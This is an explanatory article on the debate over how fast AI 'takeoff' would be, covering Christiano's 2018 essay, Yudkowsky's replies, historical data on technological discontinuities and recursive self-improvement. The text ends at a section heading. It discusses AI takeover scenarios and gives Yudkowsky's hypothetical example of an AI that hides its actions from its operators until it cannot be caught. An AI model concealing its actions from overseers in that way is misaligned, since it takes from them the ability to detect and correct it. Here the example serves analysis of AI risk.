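# The debate over Paul Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff" (2018)

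## What did Christiano claim, and what did he mean by "slow"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. People who work on AI risk have long disagreed about what that period would look like. Some expect one project to cross a threshold and quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all others. Others expect AI to remake the economy in stages, so that the most powerful systems arrive in a world that weaker ones have already changed.

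The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued over sudden takeoff since 2008, in blog posts collected in their book on the debate and again in person in 2011. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a leap lasting between a few hours and a few years.

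Ten years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side. In *Takeoff speeds*, posted on his blog The Sideways View on 24 February, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would transform the economy before anyone built the most powerful systems. He linked the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, under the title "Arguments about fast takeoff", with a short summary he had first written for Facebook. A companion piece, AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, made much the same case at the same time.

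Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do and disagreed about what the world would be like in the years before it. He pictured people making decisions about AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". His opponents, as he understood them, pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that he did not really understand their view and suspected that their best arguments were missing from his list.

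### The two premises

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff rests on two claims. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it tends to be built earlier. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact as the full one, producing nearly the same economic growth and military power. If both claims hold, an AI that transforms the world will come before any AI that could overwhelm it.

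Christiano argued that people would have economic and military reasons to build a weaker AGI first. If a group could raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AGI that would merely transform the world, and made absurd profits in the meantime. A rival that had spent less money earlier might also have a large military advantage by the time the first group was ready, and could use it against them.

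One commenter restated the argument in terms of a Pareto boundary, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. AI developers trade generality against speed, for example. If the whole boundary moves outward slowly while developers push for usefulness, the best AI available at any moment has little room to improve suddenly. Christiano accepted this as an accurate summary.

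Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He called the step from precursors to impact "massively invalid", though he did not dispute that precursors would exist. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, and 95 percent of the ability need not bring anything like 95 percent of the effect. His example was an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would do nothing while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, because it would get caught, but it would act once it could hide everything. The two systems might be hours apart in development, and the earlier one would have no effect on the world.

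He also thought the argument about profits assumed that each group could safely use the strongest AGI it could build. If control turned out to be hard, a sensible group with a world-transforming system would hold it back until it could be used to stop the world from ending, and the early profits would never come. The argument therefore depends mostly on Christiano's second premise, a claim about how impact rises with ability in systems that nobody had built.

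Christiano cited the history of technology as evidence that progress is usually gradual. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but that jump had a good explanation. He said the arguments for sudden AI progress would go a long way towards persuading him if they were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be discontinuous.

A commenter replied that Christiano had conceded too much about nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan but may not have decided it, since some historians give at least as much weight to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the firebombing of Japanese cities and the blockade. The roughly 300 bombs the United States had at the start of the Korean War would not necessarily have killed the three million dispersed Chinese soldiers who fought there. In the commenter's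 view, nuclear weapons became a complete "gamechanger" only in the late 1950s, with hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles.

The history helps Christiano, because his second premise concerns impact, and the first bombs had less impact than their explosive power suggests. But it helps less than it first seems, because scarce warheads and slow bombers limited their impact for more than a decade, and software, which anyone can copy in moments, may not face such limits.

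### His answers to the case for a jump

Most of the essay consists of replies to arguments for fast takeoff. Christiano opened each reply with a summary of about a line, paraphrased below.

| Argument for fast takeoff | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Humans far outdid chimpanzees after a modest change in the brain | Evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful; AI developers will be trying |
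| AGI will turn up as a by-product of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily |
| One key insight, the "secret sauce", separates weak AI from powerful AI | This seems rare in history, and AGI looks no likelier to be such a case |
| AI takes off on crossing a universality threshold, past which it can keep learning by itself to any level | Developers will accept higher cost or lower speed to get universality early, so AI will cross the threshold well before it is transformative |
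| Understanding of the world "clicks" all at once | He did not yet understand the argument and was unsure there was anything in it |
| Powerful AI will be far quicker to deploy than present AI | AI with an intermediate deployment time will come in between |
| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at this will precede AI that is great at it |
| Training can turn a weak system into a very powerful one at a stroke | Somebody else will already have trained a slightly worse one |
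| Output leaps when the last human leaves a process | By then the humans will have been adding a little to output, so removing them frees no great bottleneck |

Christiano did not think that several weak arguments for fast takeoff added up to a strong one, because each consideration was also compatible with smoothly accelerating growth and so did not count against it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had assumed smoothness as the starting point without justifying it. He asked readers to imagine an essay that assumed fast takeoff and then showed, one argument at a time, that the reasons to expect a slow one might fail. The objection is partly fair, because showing that an argument for a jump is inconclusive supports gradual change only for readers who already have good reason to expect it. That reason has to come from the two premises and the historical record.

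The list also included points that did not reflect Yudkowsky's views. He had never expected AGI to arrive as a by-product, and he thought the point about full automation had little relevance to his worldview. One commenter suggested possibilities that Christiano had left out, without vouching for any of them. A group might get well ahead and keep its work secret. Some technologies might suit a small, well-coordinated team better than a worldwide industry. Or the economy might become locked into hardware and products that hinder general AI before researchers realise how important AGI is.

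### The doubling test

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He expected the same pattern over other periods, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling, or some equally drastic change, happens without a four-year doubling first.

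If output doubles in T years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, or a little under 3 percent growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. In Christiano's fast scenario, growth goes from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without an intervening period at 30 percent.

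A slow takeoff can still be fast under this definition. Christiano asked commenters to consider an economy that doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then 4, then 2. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking; in exponential growth it stays constant. If the series continues through 1, a half, a quarter and so on, the doubling times add up to 32 years, when output would mathematically become infinite. In reality some physical limit would intervene. Output reaches 8 times its starting level after 28 years, 16 times after 30 and 32 times after 31. This economy passes the test for slow takeoff because the four-year doubling, from year 24 to year 28, ends before the one-year doubling begins in year 30, but the gap between them is only two years.

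The shorter wording of the definition on LessWrong left out the word "complete", and a commenter noticed that the claim then seemed true of any growing economy. If output grows slowly for three years and doubles in the fourth, it has also at least doubled over all four years. That longer interval began first, so even the most abrupt jump would appear to have a four-year doubling before it. The test distinguishes slow takeoff from fast only if the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. Christiano agreed, and said the essay had put this more clearly.

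Yudkowsky was willing to take the other side of the test if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days would count as the one-year doubling. But he thought the description of fast takeoff still misrepresented his view. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until everybody died within seconds, with no period of 3,000 percent growth for anyone to observe. Christiano was less sure of a slow takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. He told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

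### The quarrel over "slow"

Many readers already had another meaning of "slow" in mind. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined takeoff as the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence and classified it by how long it takes. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. On that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff was no slower than moderate.

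One commenter said "slow takeoff" called up science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had ample time to adapt. The commenter had previously called a takeoff of a few years "fast", because institutions could not respond properly in that time, and suggested "moderate" for Christiano's scenario. When another reader proposed saying outright whether a takeoff was measured in decades or in years, Christiano answered with the series of shrinking doublings. A process that starts with a 16-year doubling and speeds up from there does not fit clearly into either category. The choice is clear for people who picture AGI as a discrete invention with a date, but Christiano pictured a continuing process whose effects grow at an accelerating rate.

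Another commenter wanted to split the subject into two questions. The first was how large a lead one team would need for a decisive strategic advantage. The second was how much time people would have to solve the hard problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Each question can be answered in calendar time or in economic doublings, and the two answers can differ. Somebody who expects explosive growth, large first-mover advantages and AI that is fairly easy to control would hold a "fast" view on three of the four resulting measures and a "slow" view on the last. Christiano liked the division and thought the alignment question should be split again, since different tasks have different deadlines.

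Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the choice between months and years was largely irrelevant. He wrote that MIRI and Christiano disagreed about whether the world would have systems nearly as good as AGI, in every capability that matters strategically, before it had AGI. MIRI and Hanson disagreed about a more basic question, whether AGI would be a distinct piece of software invented at a particular time and place.

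Christiano was the leading advocate of slow takeoff, but he expected the period covered by Bostrom's definition to be short. He expected months, not years, between AI that is better than humans at everything and a "singularity", the point at which progress becomes explosive. He did not think this interval mattered much for strategy. If nobody had solved alignment by then, he expected people to be dead before either event.

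The LessWrong user Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", but conceded in the same comment that this difference was probably not the central one either. Years later, with the old terms still in use, Raemon returned to the complaint in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, warning that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude they had plenty of time.

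### Earlier impact

Christiano had tried to prevent that misreading. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", he argued that a slow takeoff implies AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, the economy is already in upheaval before that date in a slow takeoff, whereas little happens beforehand in a fast one.

Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date when superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed. It depends on how ability grows with effort, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further from today. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve begins to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and peaks after it.

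Both statements can be true, because Christiano measures time back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky measures it forward from the present. Raemon's later post gives a reason a smooth takeoff might come sooner even when measured from the present. If weaker AI is useful, people will use it to build better AI, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to its own development until near the end. Raemon only weakly expected this.

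Christiano expected the earlier upheaval of a slow takeoff to give policymakers time to understand what was happening and researchers time to try different approaches to safety, though only a few years. Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the time as Christiano imagined. He noted that governments had reacted to Covid without taking most of the steps that someone of Christiano's outlook would have thought obvious. Another commenter argued that a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a sudden one, because a safe AI might have to compete with unsafe superintelligences already at work instead of only having to stop humans from building one. Christiano agreed that neither world was strictly easier, and he distrusted plans that suited only one of them.

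Readers reported changing their minds in both directions. One moved towards continuous takeoff chiefly because of the discussion of chimpanzees, and another, who started from ignorance, moved "quite strongly". A third said the arguments had shifted many people's opinions. At least one reader moved away from Christiano's position, because they already knew it, had expected a stronger defence, and took the weakness of this one as evidence against it. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments. He still wanted a case for fast takeoff that made sense to him, and added that one difficulty was that its supporters seemed to have wildly different reasons for believing it.

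## Do evolution and past technology point to a sudden jump?

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated just a few million years ago, yet humans are vastly better at making technology. If a larger brain and a little fine-tuning made that much difference, tripling the computing power behind a mediocre AI might do the same.

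Christiano's answer depends on what natural selection favoured. A trait spreads when it helps individuals leave descendants fairly soon. Skill at science, or at passing on knowledge, pays off mainly for groups and over many generations, so chimpanzees were under little pressure to acquire it, even if it would have helped their distant descendants. Christiano argues that a quantity under steady selection changes gradually, while other quantities can change abruptly as side effects. He expected AI developers to select for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly be enough to win a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in 2018.

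AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published the day before Christiano's essay, gives the same answer. It also suggests that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language and other innovations that let groups pool what their members learn. If so, the comparison is little evidence of what a somewhat bigger brain can do by itself.

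### Average people and von Neumann

One commenter offered a stronger version of the argument that compares humans only with each other. People of average intelligence have brains about the same size as the mathematician John von Neumann's, but they are much worse at making technology.

Christiano replied that his answer still applied, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. If harmful mutations cause the differences between people, he argued, those differences are weak evidence about AI, since defects can leave a person anywhere between peak ability and a coma. If the differences come from a trade-off between abilities, they are facts about human psychology, and would be relevant to AI only if the trade-off involved something developers also control, such as the amount of computation. He did not think brain size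 could explain differences this large.

He also noted that machines had taken a long time to cross the range of human ability in chess and explicit calculation, but less time in image classification and speech recognition, which evolution had optimised more heavily. Language looked like an exception, because he thought AI might cross the human range there quickly even though language evolved recently.

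Christiano used running as a physical comparison. Finishing times in one half-marathon had a standard deviation of more than 10 percent. If von Neumann was four standard deviations above average, the step from an ordinary person to von Neumann would be like making a car about 50 percent faster. Christiano therefore looked up how long each successive increase of that size in the land speed record had taken.

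| Year | Record (mph) | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 40 | – |
| 1899 | 60 | 1 |
| 1904 | 90 | 5 |
| 1922 | 135 | 18 |
| 1927 | 200 | 5 |
| 1935 | 300 | 8 |
| 1964 | 450 | 29 |

The steps were much closer together than he had expected. He admitted that the figures seemed to undermine his point, and joked that he no longer thought the analogy was very good. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, a gap of about 8 years shrinks to 0.8 years, though by then he thought the exercise was becoming self-parody.

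He ended by estimating how much the von Neumann argument could shift someone's beliefs. Suppose that a wide spread in technical ability is certain if small changes to a mind have large effects, and that half of all human abilities show a wide spread anyway. Observing the spread then multiplies the odds of large effects by at most 1/0.5, or 2. Someone who thought large effects were 20 percent likely would move to at most 33 percent.

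### What a small change in design can do

Yudkowsky first responded in 2018, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. He wrote that hominids had become good at science and engineering very quickly, and that he did not see why the lack of selection for those skills rebutted this.

He explained the objection at length in 2021. Chimpanzees cannot build a nuclear plant because their intelligence is not general, and the job requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors ever faced. Human brains evolved for chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can handle all of those fields. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so there must be small changes to a chimpanzee-like design that bring many new abilities at once. Engineers could also find such a change, regardless of what natural selection favoured.

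Yudkowsky accepted that progress towards generality would look somewhat different if people aimed for it, and that gradient descent, the method of training a neural network by many small corrections, might follow a smoother path. But he thought Christiano was again treating smoothness as the default without arguing for it, and called this an argument from ignorance. A later commenter argued that if some small changes in design have very large consequences, developers who optimise for consequences will run into those jumps too.

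The human case does show that such designs exist. It is much weaker evidence about what lies between them and chimpanzees, because natural selection kept only the intermediate designs that helped their owners reproduce. Christiano's argument depends on there being useful intermediate designs that developers would find and deploy first, and we cannot tell from the fossil record whether any exist.

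The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined both parts of Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The first part is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that developers will continually pursue simple changes that make AI more useful. Ngo gave the first a 50 percent chance of being right and the second a 30 percent chance.

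To assess the first, he asked why chimpanzees have so little culture. He put 40 percent on the possibility that culture is not worth much until other abilities are in place. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The expected length of the chain from teacher to pupil is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90 percent and 20 when p is 95 percent. A slightly better learner can therefore sustain far more culture. (One reader objected that skills vary in difficulty, so the number a group can pass on might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive.)

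He put 45 percent on an explanation close to Christiano's. Language is useless without a listener, and listeners need some protection from liars, so selection on individuals may have failed to produce something that would have benefited everyone. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are complex and depend on earlier adaptations. That would also favour a fast takeoff, because an AI with the prerequisites might acquire the missing skill rapidly.

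Ngo had more doubts about the developers. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and he thought a similar oversight could happen again. Computing power keeps growing while an idea is overlooked, so if ideas and computing power multiply each other's value, an idea that comes late produces a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Developers also leave the details of a network to the training process, and they may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that general skills follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. General intelligence would then arise as a side effect, much as it did in humans.

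A commenter multiplied Ngo's two figures and got a 15 percent chance that Christiano's answer is right, if it needs both halves. The commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo replied that this was an argument about an argument about an argument, and that at each level he became less confident that it still concerned the right thing.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misjudged what the second half required, because developers need not be clever as long as they judge their systems by usefulness. He compared evolution to a physics student who doesn't study abstract algebra until a relativity problem requires it, and then learns it quickly, so that their algebra improves suddenly but their physics does not. This is a good defence against the charge that developers overlook things. It works less well against the GPT-3 example, because GPT-3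 was trained to predict text and its usefulness was a by-product.

### A better algorithm

Evolution provides only one case of a jump in intelligence, while the history of technology includes many developments that can be checked to see how often jumps occur. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that a key insight could cause a jump if AI researchers are solving some crucial problem "in the wrong complexity class", with a method whose number of steps grows too quickly as the problem gets bigger. If the number of steps grows with the square of the number of items, a million items take about a trillion steps. If it grows as n log n, they take about 20 million, so switching to the second method would give a 50,000-fold speed-up on existing hardware.

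The commenter wanted precedents in which a new algorithm gave a speed-up of around 100 times on problems of the size people were already solving. That ruled out Strassen's method of multiplying matrices. The number of operations it needs grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n^3, a reduction of less than a factor of four for matrices with a thousand rows. Christiano knew of no such case with significant economic impact. He wrote that a single one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and that if such cases were common, it would probably change his view a lot.

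The commenter's list included the fast Fourier transform, the simplex algorithm for linear programming, multigrid methods for solving differential equations and the consensus mechanism behind Bitcoin. The commenter invited others to refute these examples and rated only asymmetric cryptography as probable. It lets two strangers communicate secretly over a line that others are monitoring.

The same example came up in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later exchange about the dispute. One reader called the Diffie–Hellman key exchange of 1976 a discontinuity, because until then it was unclear whether such a system was possible. Another pointed out that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found the idea in secret and Ralph Merkle had invented a weaker scheme that nobody understood or liked. So a worse version came first, as Christiano would expect,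 but it had almost no effect.

The LessWrong commenter conceded that big algorithmic jumps are rare on problems many people care about, but thought they were less unusual on neglected ones. This supports Christiano's view if the whole industry is working on the missing piece of AGI, and Yudkowsky's if it is not.

### Counting the jumps

As of 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five cases of technology jumping ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress. It found no argument strong enough to raise the odds of such a jump for AGI above what it called an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it treated the question as open. Its full study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs, and its main results came in 2020.

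The study measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years as moderate and those of more than 100 as large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

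They found 88 jumps of at least moderate size, 39 of them large, but only ten events that produced a jump both large and robust. Katja Grace of AI Impacts described the ten events in a summary of the work, Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

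The transatlantic flight shows how such a jump can happen. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919 at about 106 knots, four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that ships had been gaining only a little over 0.2 knots a year. Aircraft had improved more gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it could not fly nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Planes then improved for years without affecting the Atlantic record, until their range reached about 1,600 miles and the accumulated gains in speed all showed up in the record at once.

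Yudkowsky could cite this as a case where a technology improved smoothly but produced a sudden result. But the precursors were visible, and Grace thought an observer could have forecast the similar jump from missiles by tracking the speed of rockets.

The number of jumps varied greatly with the type of measure. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends closer to a product's main purpose averaged 0.3, and none had a large jump. This fits Christiano's claim that the quantities people directly pursue change more smoothly. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace listed the effect of direct effort among the open questions.

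The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve it is measured against. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of naval ships had followed something closer to a hyperbolic curve, and by that measure the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Christiano expects hyperbolic growth in world output, so he may see an event as continuing the trend when others see it as a break.

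Growth rates could also change sharply without a large jump. The land speed record that Christiano had used shows no jump worth more than ten years of progress when measured against a single straight line through all the records. But its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, people who see one jump in AI should expect fast progress to follow.

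### How far the counts can be trusted

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its finding that 32 percent of trends had a large, robust one is a loose upper limit on the share of similar technologies that would. But the researchers could follow some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. Neither of the two trends directly about AI, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress.

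Nuño Sempere went through the histories of about 50 technologies, which he had not chosen for their jumps, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, plausibly contained a big discontinuity. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an AI Impacts researcher noted that AI Impacts had studied seven of those 12 and confirmed a jump in three. If the same proportion held for the rest, Sempere's 24 percent would fall to about 10 percent.

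Even that figure covers a technology's entire history, so the chance of a jump at the particular point where AI becomes general should be much lower, unless there is a special reason to expect one there. Bensinger thought humans were such a reason, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once. He saw little sense in forecasting its effects from the record of steam engines and telescopes. Shah would start from about 5 percent and saw nothing about AI that justified moving far from that, whereas nuclear weapons had at least involved new physics. They disagreed about whether AGI would be a different kind of thing from existing neural networks, and counting past inventions can't settle that question.

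### Precursors without impact

Yudkowsky claimed that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the impact. To support this, he asked for an earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of the Bitcoin inventor's ideas and had handled a tenth as many transactions. He had trouble thinking of any clear case where a near-complete precursor had a comparable effect.

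The telegraph partly supports his view. A year before the second working transatlantic cable, a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of line when the line broke, and an unfinished cable carries no messages. The first working cable, in 1858, better supports Christiano. AI Impacts measured how fast a short message could be sent, and found that the cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so Grace calculated that a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

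Penicillin comes close to the case Yudkowsky could not think of, because a worse drug came first and already had much of the effect. AI Impacts found no jump in the trends for American syphilis cases or deaths when penicillin arrived. The earlier drug seems to have worked almost as well in patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant.

None of these trends measures how much technology an invention shared with its predecessor, so they cannot test the 95 percent claim directly. Amazon and Bitcoin are not ideal tests either, because customers in such markets tend to choose the leader, and a rival that is nearly as good can still have a tiny share.

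Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that his prediction was about what AI systems could do, and that he had no strong view about systems containing 90 percent of the technology. He argued that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off.

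## Would AI that improves AI break the trend?

AI may differ from past inventions because it can work on AI, which counts of those inventions don't take into account. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement speeds up the next, so progress might accelerate in a way that it never did for ships and bridges. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will start early and build gradually.

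### The shape of the curve

Raemon found a gradual takeoff plausible but was not sure this answer dealt with self-improvement. In the LessWrong thread, Raemon drew takeoff as a set of curves and suggested that self-improvement might change the curve's shape without necessarily causing a jump. The graph was popular, and one reader later called it the best summary of what had changed their mind. Another complained that the steepness of the lines meant little because the graph had no dates on one axis and no defined quantity on the other.

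A commenter asked what would change the shape of the trend. By the time an AI exists that might decide to design better versions of the chips it runs on, people will already be using every weaker system they have to improve those chips.

Christiano made a similar point about the whole economy. Output pays for better technology, which raises productivity, which raises output again. He expected this loop to produce hyperbolic growth, and he saw self-improving AI as another technological improvement within it. But he allowed that it might be a more "local" form of improvement. This is a significant concession, because gains that stay inside one company could give that company a decisive lead.

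Raemon thought it would be very strange if the benefits of self-improvement fell exactly on an existing curve, but admitted that economic trends are often strangely regular. Christiano did not find it strange, because he thought the feedback was basically the same whether people or machines do the thinking.

In a simple model, output Y grows at the rate a × Y^(1+b). If b is 0, growth is exponential, and if b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Self-improvement could raise a, which would make growth faster, or raise b, which would make the doubling times shrink more quickly. Either change would bend the curve, but neither would make Y itself jump. Raemon and Christiano were therefore arguing about acceleration, and Raemon could be right that the curve would bend even if there were no discontinuity.

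Raemon also tried to identify the abilities that would cause the bend: pursuing goals across many domains, learning whatever a goal requires, and designing AGI. Raemon thought the effect of an AI with only the third would probably look like an accelerating economy, with many organisations building things faster, but an AI with all three seemed different in kind. Christiano asked why the ability to learn anything should arrive all at once, when systems could gradually learn faster and master more complicated things.

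### Four years of accelerated research

The most explicit argument for a sudden takeoff in the thread came from a commenter who set it out in steps:

1. At some point AI will be as good as humans at AI programming, and superintelligence will follow in less than a month.
2. Reaching that point will take roughly as much AI research as people have done so far.
3. When AI makes the economy grow quickly, AI research will increase by at least the same factor.
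4. A four-year doubling of output means growth at about ten times the normal rate, so research effort in those years will also be at least ten times normal.
5. Four years at ten times normal effort amount to 40 years of research, roughly comparable to everything done before.
6. Superintelligence will therefore arrive, at the latest, a month after the first four-year doubling ends.

The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is wrong. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which is only a little over six times the usual 3 percent. The commenter's reasoning therefore gives 25 years of research instead of 40.

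The bigger mistake is treating a growth rate as a level of effort. If research effort starts at its normal level and doubles over four years along with the economy, it averages about 1.44 times normal, so only 5.8 years' worth of research at the normal level gets done in those four years.

The research done during a four-year doubling could still match all past research, depending on how fast research had been growing. If it had grown at 3 percent a year, past research would total about 34 years' worth at the current level, and the four-year doubling would add a sixth of that. If research had already been doubling every four years, past research would total 5.8 years' worth, and the next four years would equal it. But in that case, each earlier four-year period had also supplied as much research as all the years before it, and none had produced superintelligence.

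Christiano rejected step 2. He thought doubling the total investment in AGI was quite unlikely to produce a superintelligence, though he said the argument could be partly salvaged. The commenter replied that step 2 covered only the research needed to reach an AI that could set off rapid self-improvement, and that AI would then do most of the remaining work in very little calendar time.

The commenter then restated the idea without the numbers, saying that if AI-driven growth continues for enough years, the effort going into AGI will exceed what the problem needs. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined a world that has a trillion emulated human minds but doesn't get strongly superhuman AI until years later. The commenter argued that millions of emulated von Neumanns would surely solve the relevant problems in less than a year.

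This version is more convincing, but it limits how long a slow takeoff can last and does not show that takeoff will be fast. If output doubles over a complete four-year period and superintelligence arrives a month later, the takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's definition. The commenter recognized this, and was about 90 percent sure of something like step 1 but much less sure of the conclusion.

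### New systems on steeper curves

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the debate put too much weight on leaps within a single system. In remarks that Bensinger quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares said that different groups will build AI in different ways, and that some of the resulting systems will improve very steeply when they first come online. Google's search engine, for example, improved steeply between not working and working a little. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, had no great leap in its own learning curve. But its designers had rebuilt the architecture of its predecessor, AlphaGo, instead of just training it longer, and the new system learned much faster. Soares did expect self-rewriting systems to gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not think this was the central disagreement.

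Katja Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. A leap during training counts as one only if the finished system is also far ahead of its predecessors. On this definition, Soares was predicting a discontinuity after all, and the question becomes whether a new design will be far ahead of earlier systems as soon as it works.

Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, argued over this question in 2025. Byrnes expects large language models to give way to a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain. He thinks it will seem unimportant for a long time. Once it does anything impressive that language models cannot, he thinks it may need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He contrasted this with the millions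 of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Greenblatt answered that a simple core can still take a long time to find. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, even though the models took years to develop. He also expected developers to build weaker versions of the new design first, combine them with language models and run them on very large computers. He thought somebody with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

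He used the game of Go to estimate how long an AI might take to pass through the human range. A version of AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in computing power. It would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from the level of a skilled human (2 standard deviations above the median player) to well beyond the best human (about 7.5). He expected a slower rate, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, for AI that matches top human experts. At that rate, covering the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

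Another participant argued that evolution improves designs in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. A reply compared copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Inventors developed the engine through cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copies the parts in the wrong order may have nothing that runs until the last one is in place. This is a good reply because it explains how engineers could face a jump that evolution never did. But it supports Byrnes's argument only if developers reach the new design by copying the brain, and if partial copies are no use even in combination with existing AI.

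Greenblatt estimated about a 3 percent chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave about a 10 percent chance that a sudden advance equal to at least two years of ordinary progress would occur before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 percent chance that such an advance would occur at any time before vastly superhuman AI.

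### Reactors and doubling times

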